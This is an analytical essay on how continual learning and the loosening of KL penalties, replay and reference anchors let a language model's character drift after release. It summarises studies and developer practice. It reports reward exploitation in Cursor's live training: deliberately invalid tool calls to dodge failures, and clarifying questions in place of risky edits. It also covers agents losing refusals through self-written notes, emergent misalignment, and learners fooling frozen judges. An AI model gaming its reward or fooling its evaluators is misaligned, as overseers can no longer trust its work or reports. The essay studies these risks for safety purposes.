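Very few studies follow character through more than one round of training. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on code, German summaries and science questions in various orders, merging an adapter into the weights after each task. Without replay, both models complied with more harmful requests at the end than at the start.

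The researchers then added 500 stored examples to the 5,000 examples of each task. The stored examples were 350 harmful requests and 150 harmless requests that looked suspicious. The researchers trained the model on these either to produce a supplied answer, which was a refusal or a helpful reply as appropriate, or to match the starting model's token scores on that answer, much like the KL form of replay.

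For Mistral, the average changes from the starting model were as follows, in percentage points.

| Use of the stored examples | Compliance with harmful requests | Refusal of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the supplied answers | −51.1 | +53.4 |
| Match the starting model | −5.4 | +5.1 |

Learning the supplied answers made Mistral much less likely to help with harmful requests, but it also made the model refuse far more harmless ones. Matching the starting model kept both rates near their original values. A developer who wants to preserve character should therefore prefer matching, but only if the starting model's character was good, because matching would also preserve a tendency to comply with harmful requests.

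Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tracked the "refusal direction", a pattern in a network's activity that earlier research had linked to refusing. The supplied answers rotated this direction further than matching did, yet reduced harmful compliance more. In Llama, refusals largely persisted after the researchers removed the extracted direction. A developer therefore could not rely on this measurement alone to check whether a model's behavior had stayed the same.

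In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) trained two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps with a method in which a model sets itself coding problems and learns from solving them. They tested the models on harmful requests every ten steps, and the share of safe responses declined gradually. One of the models was a base model, so the caution it lost presumably came from pretraining. In a separate test, an agent that had trained itself to operate a computer lost its earlier habit of avoiding phishing websites.

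The same study shows that character can change without weight updates. A coding agent built on a 480-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote itself notes on strategy over three rounds of programming tasks. With these notes in its input, it refused 54 percent of requests for harmful code, down from 99 percent. No anchor on the weights could have prevented this drop, because the weights stayed the same.

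Apparent recovery can also mislead. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes training a model in alternating rounds on risky and safe financial data. The model returned to good behaviour within 40 safe examples and then seemed to resist a second round of risky training. But the safe examples were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers corrected for such differences, the second round of risky training misaligned the model.

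None of these experiments applied an anchor and tracked character over dozens of updates, which is what a deployed model would need.

### Bounded and unbounded updates

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 LessWrong post, distinguishes between bounded and unbounded updates, though it treats the difference as a matter of degree. Unbounded updates can move a model arbitrarily far from the version its developer tested before release, while bounded updates can move it only a limited total distance.

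A KL penalty towards a fixed reference limits how far updates can move the model on the prompts it covers, at least while rewards are bounded. Repeatedly resetting the reference removes that limit. Replay limits change only on material similar to the replayed text, and adapters don't limit the size of an update.

A limit on KL divergence can still allow large changes in rare behavior. Suppose the reference model responds cruelly to a certain kind of message once in 10,000 conversations, and a developer holds KL(new‖reference) to at most 1 nat per conversation. The new model could then be cruel in about 15 percent of those conversations. A limit of 0.01 nats would still allow about 0.4 percent, nearly 40 times the original rate. A KL limit meant to preserve character therefore has to be very tight on the prompts where character shows.

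Drift during deployment also tends to have a direction. Before release, a developer can choose training tasks carefully and remove those that encourage bad habits. The post argues that after release, a model learns from whatever job it is doing and becomes more like an agent that scores well at that job. It compares this to how people who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and how salespeople often become better at manipulation.

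Values may also change through reflection. The post uses Richard Ngo's term "value systematization" for a process in which an agent comes to see its various values as special cases of one simpler value. Some people move from common-sense morality to utilitarianism in this way. The result can be admirable, such as concern for animals, or appalling, such as the conclusion that killing everyone would be justified because it would end suffering. A continually learning model could store what it concludes and carry it into later conversations.

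A KL penalty might barely penalize a model for replacing its old values with a simpler one. The simpler value appeals to the model because it explains most of the old judgements, so the model would answer ordinary moral questions much as before. The divergence would be large only on unusual cases where the old and new values conflict, and a developer would have to think of those cases in advance.

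The post expresses cautious optimism that better character training will make an assistant's character harder to override. It suggests that developers could continue this training during deployment, for example by giving the model a little each day before putting it back into service.

### Byrnes's argument about open-ended learning

In 2026 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that no such remedy would keep working under fully open-ended learning. He means an AI inventing new fields and building further fields on them without human input, something like what humanity has done since 30,000 BC.

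1. **Open-ended learning needs ever more weight updates.** Notes in a model's input cannot hold centuries of interconnected new ideas that pretraining never touched. The model would have to keep training on its own discoveries, until they made up almost all of its training data.
2. **The updates need an objective.** Without some test of success, the learning would go astray. With enough training on such a test, pursuing it ruthlessly would displace the kindness that came from pretraining.
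3. **Character training works only near human text.** In human writing, a promise to be honest usually precedes honest words. Training a model to act on a statement of good values relies on that link, which could weaken as the model moves away from what it learned in pretraining.
4. **A fixed judge cannot fill the gap.** If a frozen model scored the learner's conduct, strong optimisation would find ways to fool it. Weak optimisation, as under a KL penalty, would eventually fail because the learner would have drifted too far for small corrections to bring it back.

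To illustrate the third premise, Byrnes imagines a world in which everyone who wrote "I'm going to be honest" immediately told a lie. In that world, training a model on a promise of honesty would make it lie.

Byrnes doubts that language models are capable of open-ended learning. If he is right, the danger he describes would never arise in them, and his argument would apply to some other kind of AI. The evidence on anchors cannot show whether he is right, because it comes from short runs on fields that people had already invented.

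One objection to the second premise is that existing values can guide learning. People interpret what happens to them in light of what they care about, and they often notice when success at a subgoal has taken them away from what they wanted. They also learn a lot from being surprised, which involves no goal they could pursue ruthlessly. Byrnes replies that surprise corrects beliefs but doesn't show people what to do, especially in a field where nobody has acted before.

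If character training made up a fixed share of every update, as replayed text can, its weight in the training objective would stay the same however much new material arrived. The model could still behave badly in situations that the character training does not cover.

Continued character training is also the main reply to the third premise. If it began at once and never stopped, the model might never get far enough from human text for the training to fail. One of Byrnes's respondents thought character training would more likely than not hold up against forces such as reinforcement learning on long tasks, but was less confident about superintelligence. Kaczér and colleagues' results modestly support this reply, since a small share of ordinary conversations prevented most emergent misalignment. But their models were still close to human text, so the experiment does not test what happens further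 away. The findings on conditional misalignment also suggest that a model could remain pleasant in its character training while behaving badly in its technical work, where an inventor of new fields would spend nearly all of its time.

Replaying human documents does little to control the Assistant directly, but it might help preserve its character. Character training depends on the model using words such as "honest" with their human meaning, and replay could maintain that usage. None of the studies above tested this.

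Critics of the fourth premise propose self-checking, in which the model would compare what it is about to learn with its present character and reject what conflicts with it. The model's judgment would improve as it learned, so it could not simply outgrow the check. But its judgment would also reflect any drift that had already taken place, much as a reset reference does, and it might approve further changes in the same direction.

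Evidence about anchors bears more directly on this premise than on the other three. Experiments on over-optimisation support the claim about fixed judges, because models trained to maximise the score from a frozen reward model eventually got worse by the standard that score was meant to represent. The claim about weak KL penalties holds if the developer keeps replacing the reference. It needs changing if the reference stays fixed, because the pull towards the original then does not fade as the model drifts, and the learning fails instead.

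Suppose the original reference gives all correct explanations in a newly invented field a combined probability of e⁻²⁰⁰, and a correct explanation earns a reward of 1 while anything else earns 0. For the optimal model to be correct half the time, β must be 0.005. At that setting, an answer that earns 0.1 more than another has its odds multiplied by e²⁰, or about 485 million. A penalty weak enough to let the model learn the new field would therefore barely restrain any other behaviour that earned slightly more reward.

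A developer could set a loose penalty on scientific prompts and a tight one on conversations about conduct. But the loose penalty would then also cover the model's conduct while doing science, including whether it reported its results honestly. Byrnes's dilemma therefore applies to a KL penalty used alone. However, the calculation assumes that training reaches its optimum, and it does not show that the resulting model would be ruthless.

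### A forecast from the persona selection authors

Marks and colleagues hold that post-training mainly selects and refines a character learned in pretraining. They expect that massively scaling up post-training would generally make models less similar to their base models, and would give training more opportunity to build goal-directed behaviour that does not belong to any human-like character.

It is less clear whether models would stop reusing characters from pretraining. Current training mostly targets outputs that a helpful, knowledgeable person might plausibly write, and reusing a character is an easy way to produce them. Reuse might become less useful if developers trained models on very unfamiliar work, such as interpreting genomic data or directly running equipment in hundreds of factories at once. But each new pretraining corpus contains more text about earlier AI assistants, which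 could give later models a familiar character to build on, even if that character is no longer very human.

Post-training grew substantially during 2025, but Marks and colleagues did not find that their account became a worse guide to how assistants behave. They describe this as an intuitive impression. It is evidence against a rapid break with pretraining, but those models stopped learning before deployment, so it is weak evidence about models that would keep learning for years.

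### Whether closeness to human text is desirable

Even an anchor that worked perfectly would preserve whatever was in the model it was anchored to, including what that model had learned from the cruelty and fraud in human text. Emergent misalignment seems to draw on this material. Marks and colleagues describe research that found a "toxic persona" feature inside GPT-4o. The feature was more active in the misaligned versions, and adjusting it could increase or reduce the bad conduct. It was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. The narrow training that caused the misalignment had apparently brought out a kind of character the model could already write.

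Betley and colleagues' experiments also suggest that starting from a base model is no safer than starting from an assistant. When they trained a base model on insecure code, it gave misaligned answers more often than the post-trained version did after the same training. They advise caution about the exact rates, because the base model answered everything in code and it was sometimes hard to tell insecure code from a malicious answer. Still, the result gives no reason to think that returning a model to its pretrained prior would make it behave better.

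Human text also lacks some traits that developers may want. Few people or fictional characters are comfortable being switched off, work alongside thousands of copies of themselves or live contentedly without lasting memories. Many fictional AIs are bad examples. Marks and colleagues therefore favour training on stories and descriptions of AI systems that behave admirably, either during pretraining or in a separate stage soon afterwards. They cite an experiment in which more descriptions of good AI behaviour in pretraining led to a better-behaved assistant, and more descriptions of bad behaviour led to a worse one. A developer who did this would deliberately move the model's starting point away from ordinary human writing.

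The case for staying close rests more on familiarity than on human goodness. Auditors know what human vices look like, and a model that learned words from human text uses them to mean roughly what people mean. If Byrnes's third premise is right, developers can correct a model's character only because of that shared meaning. Shared meaning is separate from good character, since a model could keep it while imitating a villain or lose it while becoming kinder by some measure.

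Developers therefore have to choose what to anchor the model to. The KL penalty that prevented most emergent misalignment kept the model close to a finished assistant, and the replay method that kept refusal rates closest to their original values trained the model to match an assistant's token scores on supplied answers. Neither used the base model as its anchor. Replayed human documents may be worth keeping for a different purpose, to maintain the understanding of people that the assistant's character depends on.

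## Why developers loosen the anchors and why some keep them

An anchor works only while the developer keeps it in place. One argument holds that competition will push developers to let go:

1. Anchors make a model less capable, or make the same capability more expensive to reach.
2. Developers notice this cost quickly, in benchmark scores and computing bills, but a slow change of character may not appear in anything they measure.
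3. A developer who accepts the cost loses ground to rivals who do not.
4. Developers will therefore weaken their anchors.

Some anchors reduce capability, but others make training work better, and developers have selfish reasons to keep those.

### Why DAPO dropped the KL penalty

In March 2025, researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong released an open reinforcement learning method without a KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025) explains that when developers train on human preferences, they want to adjust a model's behaviour without moving far from the initial model. A model that learns to reason at length can move a long way from its starting point, so the researchers considered the restriction unnecessary.

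This is a reason to think the penalty is pointless for reasoning, but it does not show that it is harmful. DAPO raised Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, to 50 percent on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 30 percent for ordinary GRPO. The paper reports the score after each of five other changes was added in turn, but gives no separate score for removing the penalty, so the effect of removing it is unknown.

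The type of reward also made the KL penalty easier to give up. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the penalty is usually used to guard against errors in a learned reward, and DAPO had no reward model. Instead, a rule gave 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else, and the researchers rewrote the problems so that every answer was a whole number that the rule could parse.

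DAPO did keep a limit on each step. Like GRPO, it stops pushing a token's probability up once it has risen by a set fraction since the model generated the current batch of answers. DAPO raised this fraction from the usual 20 percent to 28 percent so that the probabilities of unlikely tokens could rise faster. But this limit moves with the model, much as a reset reference does. A token whose probability rose by 28 percent in each of 18 successive batches would go from 1 percent to 85 percent.

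Others have dropped the penalty for practical reasons. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which used DAPO's clipping to train a model for science and mathematics, removed the KL penalty because the model and a reference copy did not both fit in the memory of two H100 GPUs. At 16 bits per weight, a reference model with 30 billion parameters takes up about 60 of an H100's 80 gigabytes. A small team may therefore have to drop the penalty before measuring the effect on capability.

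### What published recipes do now

Developers who publish their methods have not agreed on whether to drop the KL penalty. Huang and colleagues observe that developers of leading open models show little consensus in their recipes, even on which objective to optimise.

DeepSeek kept a KL term when training the model it released in December 2025. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that different subjects benefit from different penalty strengths, and that a weak penalty, or none, can give better results in mathematics. This supports the first premise for mathematics but also implies that a stronger penalty helped elsewhere. The company spent more than 10 percent as much on post-training as on pretraining, about twice the share it had spent on reinforcement learning for R1, so the penalty had to limit drift over more training.

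The company's next model used KL divergence for a different purpose. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate specialists in subjects such as mathematics and coding, using GRPO with settings close to those of earlier models. DeepSeek then combined more than ten of them into one model by on-policy distillation. The combined model writes an answer, and training minimises

L = Σ wᵢ · KL(π‖πᵢ)

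where π is the combined model, πᵢ is specialist i and wᵢ is the weight given to that specialist. This has the same form as a reverse KL penalty, but it pulls the model towards copies that reinforcement learning has already changed. DeepSeek could turn the same stage into an anchor by including an earlier assistant among the teachers and giving it the conversations about conduct.

Other developers keep a penalty in some form. Huang and colleagues show that the methods Moonshot published for its Kimi models in 2025 act like a KL penalty with a regularly updated reference, though they contain no explicit one. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, which sells a code editor with a built-in AI agent, continued pretraining Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 on mostly code and then trained all the weights by reinforcement learning with a KL term.

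Resetting the reference model is a common compromise, since it keeps a penalty in the objective but lets the model move further from its starting point. In runs of 1,500 steps, Ackermann and colleagues found that longer intervals between resets gave a better balance between true reward and divergence.

*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) uses the most protective of these recipes. It trains a model in several rounds but always measures divergence from the initial model rather than the previous round's. The KL penalty applies only to tokens whose advantage is exactly zero, so it never opposes the reward on the same token. The model also learns to imitate the initial model's answers to about 2,500 general prompts per round, one for every four new samples. Forward KL is measured every ten steps on 170 separate examples.

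Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rarely publish such details about their leading models. Outsiders therefore rely mostly on information from Chinese developers of open-weight models, companies that build on those models, and academic work.

### Whether the penalty keeps a model from discovering anything new

Deng, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* that a KL penalty confines a model to what its base could already do, which would be a much more serious drawback. They start from a pattern that two earlier studies had found. Reinforcement learning improves a model's score when it gets one try at each problem, but when both models get many tries and need only one success, the base model often matches or beats the trained one. On this evidence, training mostly makes the model more likely to choose solutions it could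 already find, which fits the elicitation view of post-training.

Deng and colleagues blame the reverse KL penalty, because its optimum gives zero probability to any answer that the reference never gives. Their method, RAPO, uses a forward KL penalty instead and flattens the reference's probabilities where rewards are low, to encourage the model to try other approaches there. The table shows the percentage of AIME problems that Qwen2.5 models solved at least once in 1,024 tries.

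| Training | 3B: 2024 | 3B: 2025 | 7B: 2024 | 7B: 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 64.6 | 60.0 | 77.7 | 64.6 |
| GRPO, reverse KL | 65.6 | 64.6 | 74.4 | 65.7 |
| Forward KL only | 66.1 | 70.6 | 68.8 | 80.0 |
| RAPO | 63.0 | 65.3 | 80.9 | 71.4 |

The forward penalty and RAPO each did better than the reverse penalty in three of the four comparisons, but each did worse than the base model in one. Each year's competition has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. The researchers also did not test GRPO without a penalty, which would have been the direct way to check whether the penalty was to blame.

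Their models trained with the reverse KL penalty still solved between 12.5 and 25 percent of the problems that the base model never solved, which counts against a strict limit. Some of that may be luck, since the base model might also have solved a few with a fresh set of tries.

Sampling is probably a greater obstacle than the KL penalty to learning answers that the reference model rarely gives. Language models almost never give an answer a probability of exactly zero. Suppose the reference gives a correct proof a probability of one in a million, and β is 0.001, the value DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. Making that proof almost certain would incur a penalty of about 0.001 × ln(1,000,000), or 0.014, which is small next to a reward of 1. But if training samples 16 answers at a time, the proof would appear only about once in 62,500 groups, and until then there would be nothing to reward.

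*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) supports this explanation in small models. Across 910 runs and thirteen variations of the training recipe, the number of groups that contained a success predicted the results better than the number of problems or attempts did. This held with β at 1, far above a common value of 0.04.

Removing the KL penalty does not guarantee wider exploration, because coverage collapse can still make the best answer rarer. Cursor found that Composer 2's average score and its best score over several tries both rose during training with a KL term. This is one company's result on coding tasks, and it does not show how far the model went beyond its base, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that a KL penalty forces a choice between improving the average score and improving the best one.

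### When training fails without a penalty

In some settings, the KL penalty makes learning possible. In *Target Policy Optimization*, Kaddour (2026) trained small networks to output a string of two symbols in reverse order, rewarding them only if the whole string was right. The table shows the percentage of strings that contained a mistake after GRPO training.

| String length | With KL penalty | Without |
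|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14.5 | 66.6 |
| 8 | 27.6 | 92.5 |
| 9 | 30.0 | over 95 |
| 10 | 50.4 | over 95 |

Most groups of attempts at such a task contain no success, so the network can't learn from them which attempts were better. These groups still seem to help. When Kaddour excluded every group whose attempts all earned the same reward, the error rate in one setting rose from 6.3 to 29.7 percent. Kaddour attributes this to the KL term, which in these groups pulls the network back when updates from the few informative groups have moved it too far.

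These networks had no pretraining to preserve, and the penalty kept each one close to its own latest snapshot. The result is good evidence that a penalty can stabilise training, but it doesn't show whether staying close to a base model is useful.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) found a similar effect in a pretrained language model. It trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the arithmetic game Countdown, using answers from versions of the model up to 20 updates old. Large training systems also use answers from older versions, because generating answers and updating weights in parallel saves time. Training was stable under two ways of applying the KL penalty but unstable without the penalty. In the paper's mathematics experiments, however, raising β reduced performance.

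How a program calculates the penalty can matter as much as its strength. If a token's probability has fallen from 0.5 under the reference to 0.00001, the popular ratio-based estimate of KL divergence described earlier pushes it back up with a weight of about 50,000. *DeepSeek-V3.2* identifies such large weights as a source of noise and instability. Its correction multiplies the estimate by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the model generated it. When those two probabilities are equal, the corrected gradient gives the token a weight of ln(50,000), or about 11.

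Cursor also rejected the popular estimate, because its variance becomes extremely large when the two models differ a lot, and uses the plain difference in log probabilities instead. Subtracting that difference from the reward gave the best results in *A Comedy of Estimators*, both on the kind of problem used in training and on other kinds. Some of the capability loss that developers blamed on the penalty may therefore have come from calculating it badly.

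### Which anchors pay for themselves

Developers also want to prevent faults that customers would notice. A coding assistant will lose users if it forgets how to write SQL while learning Rust, or if it learns to satisfy the reward without doing the work. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an objective with β at zero makes no reference to the base model, which can lead to catastrophic forgetting.

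For V3.2, DeepSeek merged training on reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences into one stage, partly because training on them in sequence tends to cause forgetting. This works somewhat like replay, since every kind of task stays in the mixture. For V4, it chose distillation partly because merging weights or training on everything together often makes a model worse.

Cursor monitors its models for odd habits during training and occasionally adds a reward to correct them. At one point, a model began to leave long stretches of reasoning in code comments, and at another it stopped using any tool except the terminal. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* says that the company also trained for communication style and for how much effort to spend on a request. Benchmarks capture these qualities poorly, but Cursor found that they matter to users, so competition can favour some parts of a model's character.

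DeepSeek rewarded R1 according to the share of words in its reasoning that belonged to the target language. It knowingly accepted a slight loss of performance from this reward because people preferred readable reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.2 still has a language consistency reward for reasoning and agent tasks.

That choice is evidence that developers sometimes accept a loss to keep a model close to human habits. But the loss was small, and anyone who read the reasoning could see the benefit. A model could also keep to one language while its reasoning became strange in other ways.

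So developers have a commercial reason to keep a penalty that stabilises training, fresh on-policy data and a data mixture that includes old tasks. They often have reason to replay pretraining text too, since a small share adds little to the cost of training. They have much less commercial reason to keep a tight penalty towards the original assistant on rare moral questions, or to preserve the human meaning of words that no benchmark tests. A full penalty can even preserve the reference model's mistakes. Market pressure therefore favours staying close to a recent version that worked, and does much less to keep a model close to the original.

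Developers may have a commercial incentive to let some traits drift. If users give higher ratings to an assistant that flatters them or refuses less often, anchoring those traits will lower the assistant's scores even when the anchor works as intended.

### Cursor's updates from live use

Cursor already trains on its users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the process. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current model, turns the users' responses into rewards and updates all the weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if there is no significant regression. The cycle takes about five hours.

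Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live traffic. The model's edits remained in users' code 2.28 percent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and responses came 10.3 percent faster. With frequent updates, the model also trains on its own answers or those of a very recent version. Jackson and colleagues say this makes training less likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. In the experiments on forgetting, on-policy data also protected old skills.

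The post describes two ways the model exploited its reward. Cursor had been discarding examples that contained an invalid tool call, so the model learned to make one when it was likely to fail a task. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. The model also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. A user could easily have mistaken this behaviour for conscientiousness. The share of responses with edits fell steeply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

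Jackson and colleagues argue that reward exploitation is easier to catch in live training, because users trying to get work done will complain. This is plausible for broken tool calls, but less convincing for faults that users can't see, such as a subtle security hole, or faults they enjoy, such as flattery.

Cursor's published safeguards are regression tests, monitoring and corrections to the reward. Its post does not mention a KL penalty, replay or any test of character. Cursor uses a KL term in Composer 2's main training, so it may use one here too.

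When updates are this frequent, testing each version only against the one before it can miss gradual changes. Suppose CodeBot, the hypothetical coding assistant, refuses a kind of borderline request 90 percent of the time, and each five-hour update lowers the log odds of refusal by 0.01. The first update would reduce the refusal rate by about 0.09 percentage points. A test with 1,000 such requests has a sampling error of about one point, so it would not detect the change. After 220 updates, or 46 days, CodeBot would refuse only half the time. The same test would easily detect this drop if the developer compared the current model with the original.

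Restarting from an old model also limits how long drift can build up. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint as Composer 2, which suggests it did not simply carry the live updates into the new version. A restart removes changes stored in the weights, though similar rewards could produce them again.

A company with a specialised product has less reason to preserve general abilities. In *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Cursor's Federico Cassano agreed that every part of the weights should serve the one problem the company cares about, software engineering inside Cursor. Such a company deliberately accepts some forgetting in exchange for a model that is smaller and cheaper to serve.

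*Infinite-Parameter LLMs* (Hernández-Lobato, 2026) proposes a more temporary form of live learning. A small network would turn what a user says during a session into a low-rank change to a shared base network, and revise that change as the session continues. The stored base network would stay the same, so a developer could always return to it. But a low-rank change can be large, so the model could still behave differently from the base while the change was active. The paper specifies how to test this method against putting the same information in the prompt.

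### Whether competition decides the matter

The third premise is that a developer who accepts a drop in performance from an anchor falls behind competitors, but a small drop doesn't necessarily have that effect. DeepSeek kept its language reward, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports results comparable to those of OpenAI's GPT-5 from a model trained with such a reward. A tight anchor on character might reduce performance more.

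Restraint by a single company might still do little to slow the field. If one developer paused training for a few weeks to work on safety while its rivals carried on, dangerous capabilities might arrive almost as soon as they would have without the pause.

Acting alone is more useful with an anchor than with a pause. Whether a pause slows the arrival of dangerous capabilities depends on what everyone else does, while an anchor helps the people who use the anchored model even if no other developer has one. It helps fewer people if customers leave for a more capable rival, but a small difference in capability may not drive many of them away, since price, speed and habit also influence which model people choose.

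A developer can announce a pause publicly and end it within weeks, but an anchor on a continually learning model has to stay in place for years, and nobody outside the company can see it. The developer therefore gets little credit for keeping the anchor or blame for loosening it. It could also loosen the anchor in small steps, each with a good immediate reason, such as a stalled benchmark or a memory shortage.

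Competition therefore gives developers good reasons to keep anchors that prevent instability and visible regressions. The argument that competition leads developers to loosen anchors is much stronger for those whose only benefit is a stable character, especially under live training, where the developer measures user satisfaction every few hours and may never measure character.

### What rules and disclosure could change

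A rule that applied to every developer in a market would weaken the third premise, since no competitor there could gain by ignoring it. A minimum β would be a poor basis for such a rule, because doubling the rewards loosens the penalty as much as halving β does, and resetting the reference can remove the long-term limit without changing β. A required replay share has a similar problem, because its effect depends on which text the developer replays.

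Regulating the result would make more sense. A developer could keep the version that evaluators tested before release and regularly compare the deployed model with it on a fixed set of conduct tests. If refusals, honesty or another measure moved past an agreed limit, the developer would have to stop updating the model or submit it for a new evaluation.

The work on multi-agent training already includes a modest form of this check, a limit of 0.01 on the forward KL from the initial model. The limit was checked only after training, and exceeding it did not stop the run automatically. A rule for deployed models would need to make the limit binding. It would also need prompts about conduct, since the 170 examples in that work monitor general behaviour.

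Disclosure would be easier to introduce than a limit. Developers could state whether a model's weights change after release, how often they change, which earlier model is the reference and how far the current version has moved from the one that evaluators tested. Customers could then tell a product that receives a few tested updates a year from one that changes several times a day. Developers who consider the training details trade secrets could show them to an auditor and publish only the measured drift.

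If the tests were published, developers could train a model to pass them while its behaviour changed elsewhere. Auditors would need to keep some prompts secret and replace them regularly, while retaining enough old ones to measure change over time. They could still detect drift only in the situations they had thought to test. National rules would also not reach developers abroad or people who train open-weight models on their own computers.
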